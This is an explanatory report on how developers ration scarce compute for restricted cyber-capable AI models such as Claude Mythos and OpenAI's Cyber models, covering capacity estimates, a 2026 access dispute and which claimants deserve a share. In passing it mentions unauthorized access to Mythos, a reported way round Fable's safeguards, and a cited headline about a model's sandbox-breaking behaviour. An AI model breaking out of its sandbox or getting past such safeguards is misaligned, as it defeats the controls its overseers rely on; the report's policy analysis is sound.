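# Rationing Scarce Computing Capacity for Dual-Use AI Models

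## What is being rationed, and why some models are restricted

Rationing computing capacity for dual-use AI models means dividing limited server time among the organisations that want to run them. The models are called dual-use because they find security flaws in software well enough to help both the engineers who repair the flaws and the criminals or hostile states who exploit them. Their developers, chiefly the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore keep the strongest versions from the public and give access only to organisations they have approved. Those organisations may still want more server time in total than is available.

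In a simplified case, a developer has one restricted model and enough servers to produce 10 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. An intelligence agency asks for 6 billion tokens a day to test government networks. A power company wants 2 billion to examine the software that controls its grid. A software firm, whose product runs in thousands of hospitals and banks, wants 5 billion to check its own code. The requests total 13 billion, and no new servers will arrive for months. The developer could serve whoever asked first, raise the price until somebody drops out, cut every request by just under a quarter, or give one of the three priority. Its own researchers and ordinary customers also need the same servers.

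### What a token costs in hardware

Engineers call the running of a trained model to answer requests *inference*. Training is the earlier stage that sets the model's internal numbers, its weights, and those weights explain why a larger model needs more hardware for every token. To produce one token of output, the chips pass the latest piece of text through the model, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. Then they do it all again for the next token. A model with 2 trillion active weights needs about 4 trillion operations per token, ten times as many as a model with 200 billion. (The word "active" matters because many designs send each token through only some of the weights.)

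Memory is often a bigger constraint than arithmetic. The chips must hold all the weights in fast memory and read the active ones at every step, so a developer has to spread a large model over many chips, which lose time passing intermediate results to one another. Providers reduce this burden by batching requests, so that one read of the weights serves many users at once. But each request also needs memory for its own record of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. A user who loads a very large codebase therefore leaves room for fewer other requests in the batch.

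Developers ration inference capacity, which is the number of tokens their hardware can produce with a given model in a given time. The same servers produce more tokens with a small model than with a large one, and better software can increase output without new chips, but each extra token still uses machine time. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to advanced AI, Leicht contrasts this with software licences, which Microsoft can extend to one more user at little cost, and calls access to a frontier model zero-sum.

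Security work uses many tokens. A model looking for flaws reads code, forms a guess, writes a test, runs it and starts again, and its final report is a small fraction of what it has read and written. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained for this work, tends to reason at greater length than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on, and so uses more tokens. In one test, OpenAI asked both models to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. The general model did better with a limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when the limit was 600. The size of an allowance can therefore affect the difficulty of the problems a claimant can solve, as well as the number.

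### One discovery, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake, and a patch corrects it. Developing either one starts with finding the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three discoveries by Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the best-known restricted programme. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In FFmpeg, a video component used in many programs, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control.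 A criminal group with the same discoveries would have had three attacks ready to use. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched all three, and then published the details. For many flaws that still lacked a patch, it released only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it beforehand.

Attack and defense overlap even in writing exploits. Defenders write them to prove that a flaw is real and show how much damage it allows, which helps a busy team decide what to fix first. A filter that blocks requests for exploits therefore blocks defenders too. OpenAI measured this with a set of requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% in the version for approved defenders, which lacks the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

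Not every claimant with a respectable purpose wants a flaw patched at once. Leicht gives the example of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. If it held a stock of unpatched flaws for its own operations, it would want to know which of them Mythos could find, so it could use them before the patches went out. In the simplified case above, the software firm and the intelligence agency would both be using the same model for legitimate work, but the firm's repairs might remove a flaw the agency values.

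### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Its Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company expected models of similar ability to spread before long. Anthropic chose not to sell the model openly. It gave access to eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

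Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to run the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the text they send to the model) and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens, or about 16 billion for each of 50 organisations. Such credits remove the price barrier but don't add computing capacity. A participant with credits still needs an available server, and generous credits bring more users into the queue.

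The first group leaned towards technology companies. Organisations outside it spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. People already disagreed in April about how quickly to widen the group. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the April group had covered poorly. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than its 200 partners.

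### Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's restricted models

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released its strongest model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The underlying model is the same, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners. It tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they caught some harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

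The arrangement survived a suspension in June, when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models temporarily. The current pair dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable available to the public behind safeguards and Mythos open to organisations that pass a verification programme for security or life sciences. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic maintains that its protection is as strong as before. As Fable blocks fewer harmless requests, users have less reason to apply for Mythos.

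Prices have also fallen. Leicht expected a successor to Mythos to cost more than the original, reasoning that efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap but leave the newest ones expensive. Mythos 5 instead cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for the current model, about two-thirds below the April price. Price is only a rough guide to the hardware a model needs, because it includes the developer's margin, and cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. Still, the fall is some evidence that the April shortage, if there was one, is not permanent.

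OpenAI took a similar approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted defenders that began on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It then released a series of models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* says GPT-5.4-Cyber was intended for a programme of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, a wider group than Glasswing's from the start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. By August it had two tiers under the name Daybreak: Blue, for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and Red, for advanced research that includes writing exploits. It released the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first to a small group of approved Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model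 amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Google also now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

The two companies' methods use capacity differently. Anthropic makes Mythos by lifting safeguards from Fable, a model it already runs for the public, so the same servers could, in principle, answer both a Fable subscriber and a power company using Mythos. OpenAI trains its Cyber models further, which gives them their own weights, and it must keep those weights loaded on some of its chips even when there are few approved users. Under either method, approved users draw on the same stock of hardware as everyone else, so restricting Mythos frees no chips if the public uses Fable just as heavily instead.

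### Three limits that look alike

An organisation that fails to get what it wants from a restricted model usually learns only that it must wait or that its request has been refused. The failure can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

One type of restriction is exclusion to prevent misuse. The developer turns a claimant away, or blocks certain requests, because the claimant might use the model to do harm or cannot keep its account secure. Better safeguards and faster vetting can reduce these exclusions, but spare computing capacity cannot. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, reviews for the tier that covers penetration testing currently take longer than their two-week target because of high demand. More chips would not shorten that wait, which depends on reviewers' time.

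A shortage of computing capacity works differently, because a token that one user consumes is unavailable to the others. Anthropic's launch of 9 June involved both kinds of restriction. The company withheld Mythos 5 from the public on safety grounds. Because capacity was limited, it included Fable 5 in subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would need usage credits, and it promised to restore the model to the plans "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so".

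The remaining limit is a shortage of people to act on the results. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic described the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, tell the right maintainer, write and test a fix, and get it installed on machines that may be running a hospital. OpenAI wrote in an announcement about its security partners that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization". The security bodies Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to move faster than defenders can patch, according to CyberScoop. A claimant's absorptive capacity is its ability to turn findings into working defences, and tokens beyond that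 capacity mostly add to a list of known but unpatched flaws. Many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches as well, which can raise this limit, but those patches also take tokens, and people still have to check and install them.

Only the shortage of computing capacity calls for rationing in the strict sense, but the other two determine how large that shortage is. The developer in the earlier example has 10 billion tokens a day and requests for 13 billion. If the power company's four security engineers can keep up with only the flaws that half a billion tokens turn up, and the software firm's engineers with those from 3.5 billion, then useful demand, including the intelligence agency's 6 billion, is exactly 10 billion, and the developer can meet all of it. If the developer instead excludes the agency for fear that it would hoard the flaws, requests drop to 7 billion and some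 of the servers stand idle. The shortage returns if the software firm then hires more engineers, or if a public version of the model brings many more users to the same machines.

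## Checking whether computing capacity is the real limit

A claimed shortage of servers gives a developer a reason to turn people away and a government a reason to stop the developer adding users. Before anyone ranks claimants, somebody has to check that the limit is servers rather than the vetting queue or the supply of engineers. In April 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether servers were the limit for one model, and neither backed its position with figures.

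### The dispute of April 2026

Late that month about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, among them the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared a wider group would make misuse more likely. They also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model.

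Both worries had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos, a small group from a private online forum got into the model without permission. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the new capacity would take time to arrive.

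Anthropic first declined to comment, then said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, "Compute is not a constraint." It added that it was talking to the government about bringing in more parties. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic was considering raising money partly to pay for enough hardware to run Mythos at scale.

Neither side was neutral, since officials wanted to protect the government's access and Anthropic wanted more partners. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, two uses the company would not permit. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a way for other agencies to get round that label.

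If the officials were right, Mythos users would have faced slow replies, queues or caps at busy hours, and each new organisation would have made these problems worse for the NSA. Anthropic would also have been cutting back its other products and paying extra for hardware it could use at once. If Anthropic was right, its partners would have run out of engineers before they ran out of tokens, and the company could have expanded the group as fast as it could vet applicants.

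Anthropic's handling of its other products supports the officials. The company told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI also began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding assistant reached four million a week. The largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year would be nearly $700 billion and still not meet full demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2 April 2026). Sacks also had a point about the competition, since the research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, found Anthropic "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in computing capacity in 2025.

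Anthropic then spent heavily to catch up. On 21 April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, most of it for later. To get chips sooner, the company rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company, with 220,000 Nvidia chips. An unsigned article, *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*, adds that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool and ended the peak-hour cuts for individual subscribers. That the limits eased when the chips arrived suggests a chip shortage had caused them.

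The evidence about Mythos itself suggests that computing capacity was not limiting access to it. The officials described a risk to the government's access, and the reports mention no slowdown that had already happened. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed, and in the same month it cited limited capacity as the reason for restricting Fable 5 in subscription plans. So the company was short of hardware overall but prioritised Mythos partners over ordinary subscribers. The statement "Compute is not a constraint" could therefore be true of Mythos, and the NSA's access would have suffered only if Anthropic had changed its priorities.

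### Estimating supply and demand

The most detailed public comparison of supply with demand is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (25 May 2026). It estimates how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran one large model. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The researchers chose Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, because its design is public.

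Serving a request involves reading the prompt, which mostly needs arithmetic, and writing the answer one token at a time, which mostly needs fast memory. A rack of 72 chips can do both at once for different users, so a batch takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic, whichever is longer. For *B* users, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back, the arithmetic takes 1.5*B* milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read the model's weights 1,000 times, once per output token, and is the same for any number of users.

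Up to about 870 users, then, each new user barely slows the others. Going from 100 users to 200 lengthens the batch from 919 to 969 milliseconds and nearly doubles the output. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the time and produces no more tokens per second. This matters for the April dispute. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and if 50 organisations were leaving its machines half empty, 70 more might have barely slowed the NSA. If the machines were already full, the extra 70 would have slowed everyone in proportion. Long prompts fill the machines with far fewer users. At 25,000 tokens, typical for AI agents that write code, the threshold drops from 870 users to 130.

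Real hardware is slower than these formulas predict, so the researchers adjusted the formulas to match 111 benchmark runs. This cut their estimate for a rack of GB200 chips from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. They estimated that all the chips together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. They expect these totals to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

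Demand is harder to measure. Google reported handling 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research firm Exponential View put the world's total at about 5 billion. Both figures apparently include the text users send, and each has been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI made a separate estimate by extending the heavy use of AI at Apple and Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily, and got between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips of late 2025 could have met this demand if prompts were short, but would have had trouble meeting it with the longest prompts.

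If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, a provider that starts the year using a third of its capacity will be using almost all of it by the end. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic goes to large models. Companies can free hardware for large models by moving routine work to smaller ones. Security work resembles the case where capacity runs short, however, because its prompts are long and its users want the most capable model.

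Supply has since grown faster than estimated in May. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November that capacity for agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so most of the difference came from chips and software better suited to agentic work. Supply growth is still well below the tenfold growth in demand.

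Anthropic's own spending has followed a similar curve. Epoch AI put it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives revenue for the same quarter as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz calls that a slowdown, though 45% a quarter compounds to more than fourfold a year. Anthropic was cutting its token prices over the same period, so the number of tokens it sold probably rose faster than revenue.

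The clearest sign of strain in the filing is the kind of capacity Anthropic buys. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than long-term contracts and which it uses when demand exceeds what those contracts supply. Much of this comes from SpaceX, under leases that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's longer commitments are far larger, but the chips they will supply later can't serve Mythos users today. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the total in its title, while Mowshowitz puts it near $800 billion. Much of the difference may be the $213.8 billion that Cape Fear Advisors count as conditional or open to cancellation.

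### Falling rents in November

Within a few weeks, the market for rented chips weakened. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) lists several signs. SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that Epoch AI modelled, from at least $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to others at about $5 an hour, against a market rate of $6.53. An index of actual rental deals for the B300, a recent Blackwell chip, had dropped 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

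SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's best chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. Its analysts attributed the drop to new supply, not weak demand, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027.

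Musk disputes that there is a general glut. He said rents were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk rents out both kinds, so he has a reason to say this. But the distinction matters for restricted models, because the largest clusters are mainly for training. In Epoch AI's calculation, a trillion-weight model runs on a single rack of 72 chips, so a developer could serve many users from the smaller groups that are getting cheaper.

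Even so, SpaceX itself was looking for chips to answer requests to its Grok model, so that it could keep one of its own data centres for training. 凤凰网 reports that Musk would consider only GB300 chips that were already powered up, from suppliers with good physical security. A developer hosting Mythos would have to be at least as strict, since anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without safeguards. Cheap chips in an unfamiliar data centre may therefore not serve Mythos users directly, although the developer can move ordinary customers onto them to free up its more secure machines. And Anthropic's return of 50,000 old chips may mean only that it has better ones.

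By the end of November, the evidence pointed to a tight market that was starting to loosen. A shortage that justified rationing in April may not justify it in February, when the next large batch of capacity arrives.

### What the price of Mythos shows

The table shows how Mythos prices have fallen since April. The last column gives the cost, before discounts, of a request with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a size Epoch AI considers typical for coding agents.

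| Model | Launch (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One typical agent request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | $25 | $125 | $0.75 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 | $0.30 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $0.24 |

The last row does not prove that the shortage is over, because a price is evidence of a shortage only when the seller uses it to choose among buyers, raising it until demand no longer exceeds supply. Anthropic instead chooses Mythos users by vetting them, and in April it also gave them credits. It could have charged $25 while machines stood idle, or $8 while users queued for hours.

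Token prices don't closely follow hardware rents. Between late August and late November, the rent of a B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 48%, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. More efficient models and software, a lower profit margin, or competition from OpenAI and Google could explain the difference. Mythos 5 also shares its underlying model with Fable, which Anthropic has to price for a mass market.

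A lower price can even create a shortage. Economists have estimated that a 1% cut in token prices raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If that held for a cut this large, use would roughly triple, and a developer that had only doubled its hardware would be shorter of capacity than before.

A price sets a rough ceiling on cost. Unless Anthropic is selling at a loss, a million output tokens from Mythos 5.2 cost it no more than $40 to produce. That helps in judging how large a claim on computing capacity is compared with the developer's other uses of its machines.

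### The developer's own use of the machines

In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most went to research and development.

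The compute at stake in the April dispute looks small compared with that figure. Anthropic had offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits, about $2 million for each of 50 organisations. At the same rate, 70 more would have used $140 million of tokens at list price, or about 1.6% of the half-year's compute bill. The true cost was probably lower because list prices normally include a margin, although partners could buy tokens beyond their credits and some would have used much more. Still, Anthropic could have found the capacity by diverting a small share of its research compute. When it said that compute was not a constraint, it may have meant that it was willing to do so.

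In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when a developer should take capacity from research and when from customers. The paper is about safety research rather than cyber defence, but the accounting is similar because an extra use needs machines that somebody has to give up.

In Gan's model, a developer divides all of a growing stock of computing power among capability research (which makes models stronger), safety research and customers. The speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute in capability research, so halving that share slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. Safety research builds up knowledge *S*, which multiplies the risk of a catastrophe by *e*^(−*S*), so each additional 0.69 of *S* halves the risk. Customers' benefit grows with the square root of the compute they get, adjusted for model quality,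 so each unit taken from them reduces their benefit more than the last. A regulator tries to minimize total risk without taking more than a fixed amount of service from customers or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' service for the moment and gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each stage. However, it delays the best models, as well as the day when research no longer needs its machines and customers can use them. In Gan's main case, each percentage point of the total taken from research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days.

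The answer therefore depends on how useful the freed machines would be to customers. If customers could use all of them, taking compute from customers reduces the hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research, so customers should give up compute. If customers could use none of them, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and research should give up compute too. Gan puts the break-even point at a customer share of 63.5% once the period ends.

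The result also depends on how much compute research already uses, because a small cut to a large programme causes little delay. In the main case, Gan assumes that research uses 50% of compute. Above about 64%, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. From Anthropic's accounts, Gan calculates that at most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. At least 73% therefore went elsewhere, and Gan concludes that extra safety work should come out of capability research "rather than from customers who are already rationed".

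That 73% includes free users and internal work as well as research, so the true research share could be below 64%, as Gan acknowledges. The scenario behind the figures is also severe, starting with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. However, lowering the chance to 25% doesn't change the break-even point. The model also assumes that an hour of machine time is worth the same to every customer, whether a hospital software company or someone planning a holiday. An analysis of dual-use models has to drop that assumption.

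Developers also can't freely move machines between uses. Anthropic warns in the filing that, if its needs change, its infrastructure could suit them poorly. Some chips set up for training may serve requests badly, so not all of the 73% could go to Mythos users at short notice. Yet a reported shortage still partly reflects how much the developer has decided to spend on its next model.

### The patching backlog

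The other figure to check is the share of the output that anyone uses. By 22 May 2026, 97 of the 1,596 disclosed flaws (about 6%) had a fix, according to reports at the time. By early June, the partners had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws.

The 6% was measured 45 days after Glasswing began and makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because maintainers had probably heard about many of the flaws only days earlier. The rate of repair is more informative. If all 97 fixes came after the launch, maintainers were completing about two a day, and at that pace the remaining 1,499 would take nearly two years. The pace may well have improved since, as partners began using the model to write patches. In May, though, using more tokens to search for flaws would mainly have added to open-source maintainers' backlog.

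This supports Anthropic's side of the April argument only in part. A bank with hundreds of security engineers can fix its own software without waiting for a volunteer maintainer, so an average backlog is weak evidence about any one claimant. If the NSA wants the model for its own operations, it doesn't need anyone to write a patch, so it could run short of tokens even while maintainers had far more findings than they could handle.

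### What to measure before declaring a shortage

Before it rations a restricted model, a developer or government should be able to answer these questions for each claimant, with dates attached:

- How many tokens of this model did the claimant ask for, how many did it get, and how long did it wait at the busiest hour? Unspent credits count against a shortage.
- How full were the machines at the prompt lengths the claimant uses? A model with room for 800 short requests at a time may be full with 130 long ones.
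- How many of the claimant's findings has it verified and fixed, and is that number keeping up with new ones? If it isn't, tokens for further searching should wait, though tokens for writing patches may still help.
- What else is the developer running on suitable machines, including its own research, and what would it lose by moving 1% of them?
- How soon could it rent more capacity that is secure enough to hold the model, and at what price?

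If claimants still have useful work waiting after the first three checks, the shortage is real for them. The last two checks show whether the developer could end the shortage by moving machines or renting more. If it could, rationing is a choice. The answers go out of date quickly. Anthropic expected 300 megawatts from Colossus 1 within a month of the deal, so a developer shouldn't use a count more than a month old to decide who is denied capacity.

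## Deciding who may claim a share

Once a developer has confirmed that it is short of computing capacity, it has to decide which organisations may claim a share. Those it rejects get no tokens, however urgent their need, and those it admits must then be ranked. The developer has to judge how much good an applicant would do with the model and whether the applicant can keep it away from people who would do harm. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed rules for judging whether applicants can control access, but they have published much less about judging how much good applicants would do.

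### The claimants and their arguments

Intelligence and military agencies defend networks that foreign states try to enter, and they know things about attackers that companies don't. In their policy memo *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite the government's classified intelligence as a reason for it to run its own access schemes. But these agencies also break into other countries' networks, and a developer can't easily tell whether a request is for defence or intrusion. Anthropic's October guidance was more cautious about any organisation that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, because of the risk that the model's abilities would be passed on or repurposed.

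Civilian agencies have a simpler claim to a share. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps other departments and private operators defend themselves, so one finding can protect many organizations. Governments also write their own software, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that only the government is in a position to find and fix its flaws. The obstacle may be having too few engineers to act on the findings. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's work in 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

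Infrastructure operators, such as power companies, hospitals and water utilities, base their claim on the harm an attack would do. Many would struggle to act on what the model finds, since their machines run around the clock and some of their control systems are decades old. Moreover, intruders needed no major software flaw in three of five well-known attacks on infrastructure between 2015 and 2021. The criminals who shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote login with no second authentication step. A cheaper model that checks settings and watches network traffic might help such operators more than Mythos would.

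Makers of widely used software can fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the update. Microsoft's products, for example, run on more than 1.4 billion devices. An attack on a supplier can spread the same way. Intruders hid their code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network-management tools, and reached about 18,000 organisations. Software makers have a strong claim to admission because of their reach and their engineers, but a weak claim to free tokens because they have the money to pay.

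Open-source maintainers can have the same reach with hardly any budget, but they may not need accounts of their own. OpenAI reported in April that its free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. A maintainer who receives a report of a confirmed flaw with a draft patch gets most of the benefit of an account, and the AI developer decides how many tokens to spend on the scan.

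A security vendor can protect hundreds of clients with one account, but admission also gives it a commercial advantage over rivals without access. Independent researchers, including those who collect bounties for reporting flaws, often look for flaws where nobody else is paid to look, but there are many of them and they are harder to vet than companies.

The developer also has a claim, partly for its own security work. Since training GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI has used it to find at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and, in an operating system kernel, more than 400 that could give an ordinary user greater control. Such work requires no vetting and gives no outsider access to the model. But the developer is judging its own claim and may be competing with other applicants. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, runs on Mythos 5.2,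 the same model that outside vendors must apply to Anthropic to use.

### How US agencies fared in 2026

The US government had no common plan for its agencies' access. The agency best known for its defensive role waited longer than the NSA, the main signals intelligence service, which was using Mythos Preview by April. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which had moved in February to make its own suppliers drop Anthropic. The department argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security while its own use of Mythos was spreading, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*.

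Axios could not establish how the NSA used the model, whereas most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems. Anthropic had not named the agency among its partners, so the companies sharing the model had not been officially told that an intelligence service was using it too. Britain's equivalent agencies had access through the country's AI Security Institute, though foreign claimants face separate legal obstacles.

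CISA got access to Mythos Preview about two months after its launch. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received access about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that technology officials at other agencies were also unsure how to get the model or use it on their networks. They needed somebody with authority to tell them what they were allowed to do, and extra servers would not have solved that problem.

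The White House then began to restrict the model. The export controls of 12 June came after Amazon told senior officials about a way round Fable's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center. They barred all foreign nationals, a rule that Anthropic found too complicated to apply user by user. After the suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that the NSA, which had used Mythos during the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, had lost some of its access because of the White House.

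A developer that sets capacity aside for "the government" needs to know which office can act on the government's behalf. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose a task force led by the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council. Under their proposal, the White House budget office would direct each agency to list the security programmes that would benefit, and officials would then negotiate agreements with developers covering current and future models. Agencies would not have to apply again with each release, but the agreements would commit capacity before anyone knew how much the next model needed.

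### Three approaches to differential access

Differential access means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Policy researchers describe three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

In the most open approach, *promote access*, a developer releases the model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, perhaps with early versions or funding. This suits a model that adds little to what criminals can already download. Under *manage access*, the developer checks who its users are and gives them different levels of freedom. A major operating system maker might get nearly unrestricted use, a smaller security firm might be able to write a test exploit but not plan a whole attack, and the public would get the model with its safeguards on. *Deny by default* limits the model to a select few. In the strictest version, the owner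 runs the model on others' behalf, so a water company receives a list of weaknesses in its own systems without using the model itself.

A developer can choose among them by scoring the model on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from no cyber skill at level 0 to the skill of a well-resourced state at level 6. The model's overall level is its highest score in any area, because an attacker would use it for what it does best. A model at level 2 for one kind of task and level 5 for another therefore counts as level 5.

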